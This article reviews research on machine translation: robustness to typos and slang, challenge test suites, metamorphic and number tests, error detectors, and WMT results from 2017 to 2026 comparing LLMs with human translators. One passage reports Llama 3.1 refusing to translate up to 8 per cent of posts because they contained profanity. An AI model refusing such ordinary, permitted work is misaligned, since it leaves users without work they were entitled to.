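| Model | COMET on clean text | Swapped letters | Dropped letter | Doubled letter | Wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 87.7 | 71.0 | 64.3 | 47.4 | 73.4 |
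| NLLB | 88.1 | 21.8 | 21.6 | 3.6 | 25.1 |
| Tower | 88.8 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 2.9 | 27.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.8 | 4.5 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 8.2 |

The four models score about one point apart on clean text, so a test on clean news would have shown almost no difference between them. OPUS loses nearly all of its score when two letters are swapped in every word, while GPT-3.5 loses 4.5 points.

None of the three openly available models was specially trained or designed to handle errors. Size alone doesn't explain the change either. The NLLB version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) was about as robust as the one with 3.3 billion, but M2M, another multilingual system with 1.2 billion, did almost as badly as OPUS. Peters and Martins don't establish the cause. One likely cause is training data from the web, which can include thousands of examples of "recieve" in sentences that make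 its meaning obvious.

The improvement also holds for errors people actually made. Peters and Martins translated tweets, along with clean versions written by other researchers, and used COMET-Kiwi to score each translation against the clean tweet. About 7 per cent of the words in the English tweets were non-standard. From English to German, the noise lowered OPUS's score by 6.5 points, NLLB's by 2.7, Tower's by 1.7 and GPT-3.5's by 1.2. The real loss is, if anything, smaller, because COMET-Kiwi gives standard language higher scores and may penalise a translation for keeping the tweet's tone.

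GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and current models are probably even more robust. But its gains were uneven. With swapped letters, GPT-3.5 lost 4 to 7 points in seven translation directions and 21 in the eighth, Korean to English. NLLB's output stayed fluent as the noise increased and its translations got worse.

### What still goes wrong

On the MTNT comments, the models' scores differed much less than with artificial errors. From English to French, GPT-3.5 scored 81.3 and OPUS 77.5. At MTNT's rate of about two misspellings per 100 words, the straight-line estimate for swapped letters implies a loss of about 1.5 points for OPUS and 0.1 for GPT-3.5. Spelling therefore probably explains at most part of the gap between them and has almost no effect on GPT-3.5's score.

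Peters and Martins ran the comments through two spelling-correction programs before translating them, and every model's average score fell by at least a point. The stronger corrector improved Tower's translations of 29 per cent of sentences and worsened 35 per cent. But on text with artificial errors in at least half the words, the same corrector had raised OPUS's score by more than 40 points.

The average loss can therefore fall a lot while systems keep making errors on particular kinds of noise. A random typo leaves most of the word and all of its context intact, so a model trained on enough text can usually recover the intended word. An unfamiliar acronym or a new slang word provides far fewer clues. Such words are also a small share of most texts, so a system can regularly get them wrong without much effect on its average.

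Bawden and Sagot (2023) built the RoCS-MT set from Reddit comments selected for their non-standard English, including acronyms and words with the vowels left out. They wrote a standard version of each comment by hand and had professionals translate it into five languages. WMT used the set in 2023 and a second edition in 2025. Peters and Martins wrote in 2024 that they knew of no collection with noisy text, a clean version and human translations, but RoCS-MT already had all three.

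Nishimwe and colleagues tested six LLMs on translating RoCS-MT from English to French. Without special instructions, the LLMs had COMET scores between 72.2 and 76.4. NLLB, an older type of system, scored 73.2, higher than two of the LLMs. All six LLMs are small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026. It does show that LLMs aren't automatically robust to slang.

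Detailed instructions changed the style of the translations more than their accuracy. Gemma still mistranslated expressions that it had got wrong without them. When told to keep informal abbreviations, it produced "rn now", which means "right now now", and instructions about profanity sometimes led it to invent swear words. Meta's Llama 3.1 refused to translate 3 per cent of the PFSMB posts, and up to 8 per cent when the prompt told it to preserve profanity, whereas a professional translator would rarely refuse a text because it contained swearing.

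Speech-recognition errors have had less attention in these tests. One of WMT's 2020 test sets came from recordings of German speakers, but its source texts were transcripts prepared for translation, with no sign that they contained a recogniser's mistakes. WMT's 2025 competition included speech as well as social-media posts. In principle, speech-recognition errors are harder to repair than typing errors. If "recognise speech" is transcribed as "wreck a nice beach", the text contains no strange word pieces, and a system may translate it faithfully. A human translator with only the transcript could do the same, while one who can hear the recording would probably notice the error, so a comparison has to specify whether the system and the translator each get the recording or only the transcript.

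### Human translators on the same text

Belinkov and Bisk asked a native German speaker to translate a scrambled sentence, a German version of an internet joke which says that people can read words with their middle letters in any order. The speaker didn't know the joke but translated the sentence correctly. One of the translation systems produced "Cambridge Universtte is one of the most important features" and then repeated itself. Belinkov and Bisk also cite a psychological experiment in which such scrambling slowed readers by only 11 per cent.

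This makes it very likely that people coped with misspellings far better than the systems of 2017 did. But the evidence comes from one person and one sentence, and reading scrambled words is easier than translating a stranger's slang. Michel and Neubig found that the professional translations they had ordered for MTNT varied in quality, and they suspected that social-media text is difficult even for humans. They removed the poor translations from the test set, so the remaining ones are better than those a customer would have received.

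WMT's robustness tasks could have compared human and machine translation directly. In 2019, professional raters scored both the human and machine translations of each comment without being told which was which, but Li and colleagues published only the machines' scores. The best French-to-English system averaged 85.3 out of 100, but readers can't tell how close that was to the human translators' average. In 2020, Specia and colleagues also had the human translations rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, and treated the result as an upper bound for the machines.

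RoCS-MT can't fill this gap, even though it has professional translations of very noisy comments. Bawden and Sagot gave the translators cleaned-up versions of the comments so that the references would be good and consistent. The translators therefore never had to work out what the originals meant, which is the hard part of the machines' task.

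## Which tests find errors that an average score hides?

An average can also hide errors that are much more dangerous than mistranslated slang. Suppose judges give one system 90 points out of 100 on each of 200 sentences. A second system gets the same scores, except for a 0 on one sentence where it turns "do not exceed the dose" into "exceed the dose". Its average is (199 × 90) / 200 = 89.55, less than half a point below the first system's, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

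A normal test set may also miss such an error altogether. If a system makes the error once per 1,000 sentences on average, there is an 82 per cent chance (0.999²⁰⁰) that it will not appear in 200 random sentences. Researchers have therefore designed tests for particular errors.

### Sentences written to be difficult

A *test suite* is a set of examples built to test one kind of difficulty, or several kinds separately. *ACES* (2022) traces the idea to work by King and Falkedal in 1990. *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation* (Isabelle, Cherry and Foster, 2017) presented an early suite for neural systems, made up of 108 short English sentences whose closest French equivalents have a different structure. For example, "John misses Mary" is "Mary manque à John" in French, literally "Mary is lacking to John". If a system keeps the English order and writes "John manque à Mary",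 the sentence means that Mary misses John.

Nearly all the words were common in the training data, so unknown words could not explain a failure. For each translation, three bilingual judges answered one yes/no question, such as whether the verb agreed with its subject, and ignored other mistakes. All three gave the same answer for 89 per cent of the translations.

| System | BLEU on WMT's 2014 test set | Passed |
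|---|---|---|
| Statistical | 34.2 | 31% |
| Statistical, with extra French text | 36.5 | 32% |
| Neural | 36.9 | 53% |
| Google Translate, December 2016 | not tested | 68% |

The extra French text raised the statistical system's BLEU score by 2.3 points but its pass rate by only one percentage point. The neural system scored only 0.4 BLEU points higher than this improved system but passed 21 percentage points more of the suite. All four systems failed all three sentences like "John misses Mary". With so few sentences of each type, the suite could reveal a weakness but not measure it precisely.

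A test suite also works in only one translation direction. *A Challenge Set for French --> English Machine Translation* (2018) gives the example of "know", which becomes "savoir" or "connaître" in French depending on the grammar of what follows. A system translating from French doesn't have to make that choice, so the researchers had to write new sentences to test that direction.

Those results are out of date, but the method is still in use. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) has developed its test suite over several years of WMT competitions. Manakhimova, Kulinovskaya and colleagues (2025) used it on ten leading systems in *Fine-Grained Evaluation of English-Russian MT in 2025*. The suite has 465 items covering 55 phenomena, including idioms, false friends and verb tenses. Each item comes with patterns that match known good and bad translations. A linguist decided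 whether to pass the 45 per cent of outputs that matched none of these patterns.

| System | Passed | Average human score at WMT |
|---|---|---|
| Wenyiil | 93.1% | 78.2 |
| Algharb | 93.1% | 73.3 |
| Yandex | 93.1% | 72.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 83.4 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 89.7% | 80.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.5% | 76.2 |
| Claude 4 | 89.5% | 75.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89.2% | 73.6 |
| CommandA-WMT | 86.5% | 73.2 |
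| UvA-MT | 83.7% | 69.1 |

Yandex's system came ninth in WMT's human evaluation but tied for first on this test. The three systems that shared first place each failed 32 items. Most systems translated "sponsor" in "jointly sponsor the legislation" with a Russian word that rarely has that meaning. One system translated "Enjoy your meal" with a verb form that Russians never use in this sense, then added a note describing the phrase as a common colloquial expression.

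Many of the failures are far less serious. The linguists expected the standard of a published translation and rejected versions that were grammatical but followed the English too closely, so a failed translation may be clumsy but not misleading. Results for individual categories can also rest on very few items. The largest gap between systems was in "verb semantics", where Wenyiil passed 100 per cent of the items and UvA-MT 43 per cent, a difference of only four sentences out of seven.

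Manakhimova and colleagues saw clear improvement over previous years. For "They shuddered home under the hailstorm", the better systems described people trudging home through the hail and hunching against the cold, as a Russian writer might. The remaining errors reminded the researchers of beginners' work in translation courses. But they did not give the test suite to any human translators, so their results don't show how a beginner or a professional would have scored.

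### Changing one word

Writing a test suite takes someone who knows what a correct translation looks like. A *metamorphic test* avoids this by changing the source text in a controlled way and checking whether the translation changes as it should. *Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning* (2024) credits Pesu and colleagues with the first such test for machine translation. He, Meister and Su (2019), in *Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation*, proposed a version that works on ordinary sentences. It assumes that replacing one word with another of the same type should leave the grammar of the translation roughly the same. The procedure has four steps:

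1. Hide one noun or adjective in the source sentence and have a language model suggest other words that fit the gap. Keep the suggestions that are the same part of speech, and repeat this for the other nouns and adjectives.
2. Translate the original sentence and all the variants.
3. Run a parser on each translation. This is a program that labels the grammatical relations between words, such as which noun is the subject of which verb.
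4. Compare the translation of each variant with that of the original. If the structures differ by more than a chosen threshold, report the pair as a possible error.

The distance between two translations A and B is

d(A, B) = Σ |nᵣ(A) − nᵣ(B)|

where nᵣ is the number of relations of type r, and the sum runs over all types.

For example, take "I live on campus with smart people" and replace "smart" with "cute" and then "tall". Google Translate's Chinese was correct for "smart" and "cute". For "tall", it meant "I live on campus, I am tall". A rough count by hand of the relations in the Chinese gives:

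| Relation | "Smart" version | "Tall" version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Phrases attached to the verb | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Small words that mark or link phrases | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Adjectives attached to a noun | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Added clauses | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The distance between the "tall" version and the "smart" one is 6. The "cute" version has the same structure as the "smart" one, so its distance is 0. With a threshold of 4, which worked well in the researchers' experiments, the test would report only "tall".

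He et al. ran the test from English to Chinese on 200 sentences from CNN articles, then checked every report themselves. For Google Translate, 64 of about 92 reports contained a real error. For Microsoft's Bing translator, 70 of 100 did. In one of them, Bing's translation kept the fact that Donald Trump's former lawyer Michael Cohen had pleaded guilty to lying, but left out that he had lied to Congress, which made the lie a crime.

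Some false alarms came from bad replacements, such as "on the fact" for "on the way", and some from parser mistakes. Others arose because a sentence can have several correct translations with different structures. Raising the threshold to 15 increased the share of correct reports for Bing to 86 per cent, but produced fewer reports.

These figures describe the online services of 2019, and the researchers noticed that some of the errors disappeared after they published their data. Many of the errors occurred only in variants of the 200 original sentences, so the figures don't mean that Google mistranslated 64 of the originals. The test also can't detect an error that leaves the grammar intact. If a system turns "six feet" into "six metres" in every version of a sentence, the structures match and the test reports nothing.

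### Numbers

Wrong numbers are easy to overlook because the sentence around them can be perfect. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *As Easy as 1, 2, 3*, took sentences such as "CNBC reported there were at least [number] cases worldwide" and filled the gap with random numbers in 25 formats. A program checked whether the right number appeared in the translation, in digits or in words. The researchers tested two commercial services, which they called A and B, and several research systems on translation between English and German, Chinese, Tamil and Nepali.

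Whole numbers in digits were the easiest to translate, though service A got only 18 per cent of them right from English to Nepali. Numbers written as words were the hardest, with an average pass rate of 71 per cent. Decimals also caused errors, because German uses a comma where English uses a point. All three systems that translated a German sentence about a flight lasting "85,619 Stunden" wrote "85,619 hours" in English, which turned three and a half days into almost ten years.

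The overall averages are misleading even here. In the six directions that both services covered, A averaged 96 per cent and B 90, according to the published figures. A's overall average of 81 per cent is lower than B's 90, but it includes Nepali, where A did worst and which B didn't offer.

Like the 2019 results, these pass rates describe older systems. They also don't estimate how often users would see a wrong number, because the tests include text that few people need to translate, such as a flight time given to a thousandth of an hour.

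### Searching a million sentences for rare errors

In *SALTED*, Raunak, Post and Menezes (2022) searched ordinary text instead. They translated up to a million English news sentences into German and checked the results with seven detectors, programs that each look for one type of error, such as a changed unit, a changed currency or missing content.

The detector for units has a table of acceptable translations. If the English has a number followed by "feet", the German must contain "Fuß" or another listed form. The researchers checked 100 of the first version's alarms by hand, and 28 were false, often because of idioms like "missed by a mile". Requiring a number before the unit cut the false alarms to 6, and adding missing words to the table eliminated the rest. In a final check on fresh sentences, the seven detectors raised 191 alarms, 5 of them false. All 5 came from the detector for numbers,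 which misread some unusual fractions.

In January 2021, the detectors found these totals in 100,000 sentences translated by three commercial services:

| Service | Errors found |
|---|---|
| Google | 318 |
| Amazon | 54 |
| Microsoft | 25 |

Google's system changed "stay 6 feet apart" in a pandemic reminder to 6 metres. Microsoft's system translated "The Cougars are supposed to play No." as two German Wikipedia headings, "Weblinks" and "Einzelnachweise" (references). The winner of WMT's 2021 news competition made 1,226 detectable errors in a million sentences, or about one in 800. The researchers work for Microsoft, whose system did best, so the comparison between companies would be more convincing if an outside group had repeated it.

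The false-alarm rate also depends on what counts as an error. The researchers' rules treat "10 miles" translated as "16 km" as wrong because, in their view, a translation system can't be trusted with arithmetic. Many readers would prefer the conversion. The rules also don't account for how much an error matters. For example, they flag a translation that changes a free kick from 30 yards out to one from 30 metres, an error few football fans would mind.

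Raunak and colleagues then showed that the more dangerous system can get the better average score. They trained one system on all of WMT's 2020 English–German data and another on the same data after standard filtering to remove bad sentence pairs. The lower rows of the table show the number of errors in a million translated sentences.

| | All data | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 32.4 | 31.4 |
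| COMET | 42.1 | 38.1 |
| Missing content | 742 | 309 |
| Wrong numbers | 1,000 | 503 |
| Hallucinations | 37 | 0 |
| Wrong units | 141 | 151 |

A developer with only the top two rows would choose the system that left out content more than twice as often.

One trained metric, a version of COMET that needs no reference translation, failed to give low scores to individual sentences with wrong units. Of 100 translations with confirmed unit errors, only three were in the worst-scoring tenth of the million, where chance alone would have put about ten. A sentence telling children to stay "six metres" apart scored higher than the corrected version. Metrics have changed since 2022, so current ones may do better, but a developer can't assume that a metric that agrees with people on average will also detect a wrong unit.

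### WMT's call to "break LLMs"

Teams competing at WMT translate outside test suites along with the normal test set, and each suite's creators check the results in their own way. In 2025, for the second year running, the organisers invited suites under the slogan "Help us break LLMs". Six took part, with 72,449 source segments across all language pairs. RoCS-MT, the set of Reddit comments, accounts for 59,340 of these segments, apparently because the organisers counted its texts once for each of 12 target languages.

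Of the suites other than RoCS-MT and DFKI's, three tested specialist language and one tested gender. Kocmi and colleagues summarise the results in their report on the 2025 competition.

Two of the specialist suites were for English to Icelandic. One has 300 passages about football, basketball, chess, gymnastics and golf, with 971 uses of terms that have established Icelandic equivalents. The other covers scientific, technical, financial and social terms from the European Economic Area (EEA) agreement. Both found that systems often used the wrong term or translated the same term inconsistently. The ranks of four systems show how much depends on the test:

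| System | Human evaluation | EEA terms | Sports terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Erlendur | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| ONLINE-G | not evaluated | 1 | 9 |

Kocmi and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from such comparisons, because the suites differ in size and method and the ranks don't always account for chance. Still, someone translating European regulations into Icelandic would do well to check the terminology, even in a highly ranked system's output.

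The third specialist suite tests English-to-Hindi translation on 5,000 legal sentences. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Llama 4 Maverick did best. Its creators scored the translations with six automatic metrics, including BLEU and COMET, so the results, like an ordinary average, show little about whether any system reversed the meaning of a clause.

The gender suite, GENDER1PERSON, uses 1,000 Amazon product reviews written in the first person. The English "I bought" doesn't show the writer's gender, but a Russian past-tense verb does, and Serbian has similar forms. The score runs from −100, if every translated review has a female writer, to 100, if every writer is male. Most systems favoured men, and none favoured women overall. Seven systems in each language scored between −10 and 10, which the creators count as balanced. But those systems favoured men for some kinds of product and women for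 others, and these biases cancelled out in the overall score.

A judge who scores one review at a time has no reason to mark down either form, since the English allows both. The bias becomes visible only when someone counts the choices over many reviews and groups them by product. Manakhimova and colleagues did find one improvement on their own sentences. 33 of 42 systems produced forms such as "купил(а)", which covers both "he bought" and "she bought", and they had not seen systems do this consistently before.

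In its call for the 2026 round, WMT (2026) warned that serious flaws can be "hidden in the average" of otherwise excellent output. It allowed test suites in any language pair and let their creators attach an instruction to each text. For instance, an instruction could state the speaker's gender, and the suite could check whether the translation respects it. Creators could also use LLMs to write and grade their suites if they explained how and avoided introducing bias. That makes large suites much cheaper, but an LLM judge may overlook the same mistakes that an LLM translator makes.

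### How often would a user see these errors?

The main objection to such tests is that a failure rate on difficult sentences doesn't predict the failure rate in ordinary use. Google Translate failed 32 per cent of the 2017 suite, but those sentences were chosen because they are hard to translate into French, and everyday text such as email isn't made up of them. The overall score also depends on how the designers group their examples. On DFKI's suite, Shy-hunyuan-MT leads Claude 4 by 89.7 per cent to 89.5 if every item counts equally, but Claude 4 leads by 90.0 to 88.4 if every category does.

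Raunak and colleagues made a metamorphic test by replacing the units in sentences with others, such as "metres" with "yards". Their research system made 4,503 unit errors in 204,029 altered sentences, or 2.2 per cent. The systems they trained had a much lower rate in ordinary news sentences, about 0.01 per cent, partly because most of those sentences contain no unit. A newspaper reader can't use the 2.2 per cent figure to judge how often to expect unit errors.

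The designers of these test suites mostly accept this objection. Isabelle and colleagues wrote that random samples of real text are still needed to predict how a system will perform on new text, and that their suite was meant to supplement such samples by showing developers what to fix. The objection applies much less to detectors run on ordinary text, which estimate how often an error occurs, at least in news. These estimates are minimums because the detectors ignore doubtful cases and cover only seven types of error.

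None of these studies gave human translators the same test, which is a bigger gap for judging human parity. People also misread numbers and, as Freitag and colleagues found, leave things out. It is therefore unknown whether a system that changes a unit once in 10,000 sentences is worse than a tired professional.

The tests have a better record at finding and fixing faults. Raunak and colleagues generated sentence pairs with correctly translated units and trained one of their systems a little further on a mixture of these pairs and ordinary text. With 20,000 of the new pairs, unit errors fell from 19 to 2 per 100,000 sentences, while the system's BLEU score stayed at 31.4.

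## How do recent models compare with human translators on harder test sets?

Besides inviting test suites, WMT's organisers have made their general test set harder. WMT says in its 2026 call for test suites that generic test sets sometimes don't distinguish machine output from human translation. The results of the general competition are the best public evidence on how LLMs compare with human translators.

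Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, reported that the human translation was in the top cluster for 7 of 11 language pairs. But translations can share a cluster simply because the test failed to separate them. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes a second round of judging on a sample of the 2024 output. WMT's ratings of that sample put seven of eight translations in one cluster, while the new method could separate all eight. Machines beat the human translation on accuracy, but the overall order depended on the scoring method, so there was no clear winner.

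### How the 2025 test set became harder

For most target languages, the English part of the 2025 test set has four kinds of text, with about 9,000 to 10,000 words of each (English–Czech also has dialogues):

- **News:** 14 opinion pieces from February 2025. The organisers chose opinion because it tends to have a more complex, literary style than reports of events.
- **Social media:** nine threads from the social network Mastodon, with screenshots of the conversations.
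- **Speech:** 62 clips of 30 to 50 seconds from YouTube videos, including lectures, interviews, vlogs and sport. Competitors got the video and a transcript by the speech-recognition program Whisper, errors included.
- **Fiction:** the two chapters of amateur fiction mentioned earlier.

The organisers selected the news, social and speech texts with a language model based on work by Proietti and colleagues, also from 2025. The model was trained to predict how good a translation will be from the source text alone, so it can only learn which kinds of source text tend to have low-scoring translations. The organisers ran it on every paragraph they had collected, averaged the predicted scores for each document, and kept the documents with the lowest averages. They then read these and threw out any that were garbled. For speech, the model eliminated 90 per cent of the clips, and the manual check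 eliminated about two thirds of the rest.

The organisers used a second filter to choose which texts people would score, keeping the half of the test set on which the systems' translations differed most. Judges learn little from comparing near-identical translations, so this uses their time well, but it probably also removes many easy texts.

Because of these filters, a system that averages 85 on this material would presumably do better on ordinary email. The organisers also looked for texts that are difficult for machines, which aren't necessarily difficult for people, so any bias in the selection should favour the human translators.

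### Who won in 2025

Human translations reached the top cluster in 6 of the 15 language pairs that included them. The table covers the 13 pairs that used ESA scores, ordered from the largest human lead.

| Language pair | Human | Best machine | Human's rank range |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 1 |
| English–Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 1 |
| English–Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 1 |
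| English–Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 (GPT-4.1) | 1 |
| English–Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 2 |
| English–Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 2–3 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 4–6 |
| English–Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 5–8 |
| English–Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 3–4 |
| English–Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 6 |
| English–Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 (Algharb) | 11–13 |
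| Czech–German | 82.8 | 90.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 9–12 |
| English–Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 9–11 |

Evaluators scored the other two language pairs with MQM. From Japanese to Chinese, the human translation ranked first by itself, with an average penalty of 3.5 points against 4.4 for Gemini. From English to Korean, the human translation shared the top cluster with two machine translation systems.

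The best-machine column flatters the machines a little. It compares one human translation with the highest scorer among about 18 systems, and the highest of many noisy scores is likely to be partly lucky. Following a single system avoids this. Gemini 2.5 Pro was significantly better than the human translation in eight pairs and significantly worse in five. In the remaining two, Korean and Chinese, the difference was not significant. (The organisers write that Gemini was in the top cluster in 14 of 16 pairs. Their ranking tables put it there in 10, and the figure of 14 fits only if one leaves out the human translations.)

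By 2025 a general-purpose model was beating professional translations more often than it lost to them, on texts the organisers had selected to be hard for machines. This is much stronger evidence than the claims from 2016 to 2020 rested on, because the judges had the surrounding document, the source texts were original writing, and there were many more languages. Gemini also had an advantage over most of the other LLMs because it reasoned before answering, though Kocmi and colleagues don't know how much this contributed to its lead. It cost about $251 to run on the main test set, compared with $32 for GPT-4.1.

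It is hard to find a rule that predicts where human translators still win. Icelandic and Estonian have few speakers and relatively little training data, which might explain the human lead. But the human translation also won in Japanese, which has plenty of data, and Gemini won in Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal with much less. Some of the variation must come from the human translations. A different agency may have translated each language, and a machine's 13-point lead in Russian could reflect a weak human translation as much as a strong system. The judges varied too, and a single person scored all the Czech–German translations.

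A second evaluation of the Serbian translations again put Gemini first. A machine translation researcher with experience as a translator reviewed 40 documents in nine versions, including the human one, and marked both errors and "rewards", meaning passages that departed from the wording of the English, kept its full meaning and sounded completely natural. Gemini had fewer errors and a higher overall score than the human translator, as in the official results. The human translation was about level with GPT-4.1 and Shy-hunyuan-MT, which had both beaten it in the official scores. Rewards made up about 4 per cent of the words in the human translation and 3.5 per cent in Gemini's. GemTrans, a mid-ranked system that also made many grammatical errors, had the highest share, at 5.7 per cent. Of the 15 document translations without errors, seven were Gemini's, five were Shy-hunyuan-MT's and three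 were human.

This was one person's opinion of a small sample, but it suggests that the official scores may have understated the human translation's quality, though not by enough to reverse Gemini's win. It also counts against the idea that machine translations win only by being correct but dull.

### When the score hides the wrong language

The human translator's narrow win in Egyptian Arabic looks odd next to the other scores. Gemini scored 60.6, 16 points behind GPT-4.1, and nine of the 18 machines scored below 4. These nine included Algharb, which came first in Chinese, and Wenyiil, which shared first place in Ukrainian.

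Kocmi and colleagues noticed that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, when the task called for Egyptian Arabic. A translation that scored 3 might therefore be perfectly clear to an Egyptian reader but in the wrong variety. The human translator's advantage over most systems in this language pair probably comes more from following the instructions than from understanding English better.

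For Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, Gemini averaged 9.8 points out of 100 and the human translation 9.6. Both scores are close to the "no meaning preserved" end of the ESA scale, and Kocmi and colleagues call the translations largely unusable. Many systems produced Swahili instead of Maasai. Gemini ranks first in the significance test, although a gap of 0.2 points makes no practical difference. It would therefore count as at least matching a human translator of Maasai under the definition that many parity claims have used, despite the poor quality of both translations.

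The human score is hard to believe. A professional who knows the language should be able to convey more than a tenth of what a text says, so either the agency's translation was very bad or the judges used the scale in an unusual way. There are signs that the judges used the scale unusually. Across all the translations, the Maasai judges marked an average of 1.2 major errors and 0.2 minor ones per segment. The Bhojpuri judges marked more of both, 2.0 and 1.7, but gave most systems scores above 70. The Maasai judges' counts may be low because they highlighted whole passages as single errors, but they also agreed poorly with each other when scoring the same translations. Near-equal scores at the bottom of a scale can't show that a machine has reached professional quality, and here they may not even show that the two translations were equally bad.

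### Speech was hardest and fiction easiest

Kocmi and colleagues also published the best scores for each kind of text, counting the human translation as an entry. The last row is the average for 11 target languages with English source texts, excluding Maasai and Korean.

| English to | Fiction | Social media | News | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian | 96.8 | 88.9 | 83.0 | 71.0 |
| Icelandic | 87.4 | 86.8 | 88.4 | 87.3 |
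| Egyptian Arabic | 88.4 | 84.3 | 74.7 | 80.8 |
| Average of 11 languages | 94.5 | 89.0 | 87.5 | 82.8 |

Speech had the lowest score in 8 of the 11 languages. Kocmi and colleagues think the automatic transcripts are the likely cause. The judges watched the video while scoring, so a system lost points when it faithfully translated a transcription error. Competitors could also work from the video, but only with a model that handles audio. For the Czech clips, the human translators had a better source text because someone had first corrected the transcripts against the video. Gemini still beat the human translation overall in both Czech-source pairs.

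The high scores for fiction are limited evidence that machines can translate literature well. The organisers had only one English story, so they couldn't select the difficult parts as they had with the other three kinds of text. The story was also simpler in at least one respect, averaging about 11 words per sentence, compared with 24 in the opinion pieces. Kocmi and colleagues acknowledge that judges who mark errors have little reason to penalise a translation that is correct but loses the author's voice. A test of whether readers enjoy the machine translation as much as a human one could produce quite different results.

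Even the best system in a language often failed to score above 90 on a segment, but for most segments at least one entry did. This helps explain why teams in the next competition put so much effort into producing many translations and choosing between them.

### What people scored in 2026

WMT's organisers presented the next round in Budapest in October 2026. Machine Translate's *WMT26*, a conference programme, lists their report with the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". "Contrastive" refers to side-by-side judging, and "dynamic" to WMT's plan to show evaluators fewer translations from the weaker systems as results came in. Each text also came with instructions, and ignoring them counted as an error.

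The new languages also made the competition harder. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced Armenian, Belarusian, Kazakh, Northern Sámi, Ligurian and Ladin among the additions. The last two are small Romance languages spoken mainly in northern Italy.

In WMT's 2026 round, people scored some translations that humans had made from scratch, although the task notes had given the impression that there would be none. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) lists such translations for 7 of 21 language pairs: Czech to German and Vietnamese, and English to Icelandic, Estonian, Northern Sámi, Ligurian and Ladin. It lists human corrections of machine output for six pairs. There was no from-scratch translation into Chinese, Russian or Arabic, so the round can't show whether the machines' 2025 wins in Chinese and Russian would hold against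 a better human translation.

*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) recomputed the results for 16 language pairs from WMT's released ratings. Human translation from scratch came first of 44 entries. Corrected machine output came second under one way of calculating the average and eighth, behind six competing systems, under another.

The two averages differ because some documents have many more segments than others. A spoken clip counts as one segment, while a set of software messages can have up to 37. For the entry Kanojia and colleagues analysed most closely, speech made up 20 per cent of the segments but 66 per cent of the documents. Averaging by document therefore gives much more weight to speech, which machines translate poorly.

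### How large was the human lead?

The mix of languages partly explains the apparent reversal from 2025 that put human translators in first place. Among these 16 pairs, the from-scratch human translations were apparently from English into Icelandic and Estonian and from Czech into German. Icelandic and Estonian, which supplied most of the segments, were among the languages in which people had already won in 2025. The machines' averages also cover other languages, with different judges. Kanojia and colleagues therefore treat the overall ranking as only descriptive.

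Kanojia and colleagues' data do allow a rougher but fairer comparison. They had entered PseudoRef, their own set of translations, in all 16 language pairs. Seven models translated each document, and software picked one version. PseudoRef came thirteenth by segment, but it can still be used as a common point of comparison. They published its distance from the human translations on identical segments and, for each language pair, its distance from the average of six of the strongest systems: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, TRIVE, Wayfinder, Lumen and UvA-MT.

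Those six led PseudoRef by 6.2 points in Czech–German (192 segments), 3.4 in English–Icelandic (647) and 3.2 in English–Estonian (591). Weighted by the number of segments, that is

(192 × 6.2 + 647 × 3.4 + 591 × 3.2) / 1,430 ≈ 3.7 points

The remaining figures for the systems in this table come from the same calculation, applied to the four pairs with corrected machine output and to averages by document.

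| Lead over PseudoRef, in points | By segment | By document |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation from scratch | 5.7 | 11.3 |
| Six strong systems, same three pairs | 3.7 | 7.7 |
| Machine output corrected by people | 5.8 | 12.7 |
| Six strong systems, same four pairs | 6.8 | 9.5 |

By this estimate, human translators working from scratch were about 2 points ahead of a typical strong system by segment, and between 3 and 4 points ahead by document. The human lead of 5.7 points over PseudoRef has a margin of error of more than a point in each direction, and the systems' figures also have margins of error. The human and machine figures don't cover exactly the same segments either. The true advantage by segment could therefore be much smaller than 2 points, and the best of the six systems in a given language may well have equalled the human translator.

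The systems in this comparison are more elaborate than the Gemini of 2025. For UvA-MT, Wu and colleagues used eight drafts of each document from GPT-5.4 and eight from Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the human translator's single version was compared with the best of 16 drafts.

Most of the human advantage seems to come from speech. Human translations from scratch averaged 83.4 on spoken segments and 83.8 on everything else, while PseudoRef averaged 69.2 on speech and 80.2 on everything else. The strong systems lost less on speech. The published gaps imply that Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged about 79 there, although over more language pairs. The judges again scored against the video. A person who can watch the clip has an advantage over a program that gets only a faulty transcript, but that advantage comes from having more information, not necessarily from being better at translating.

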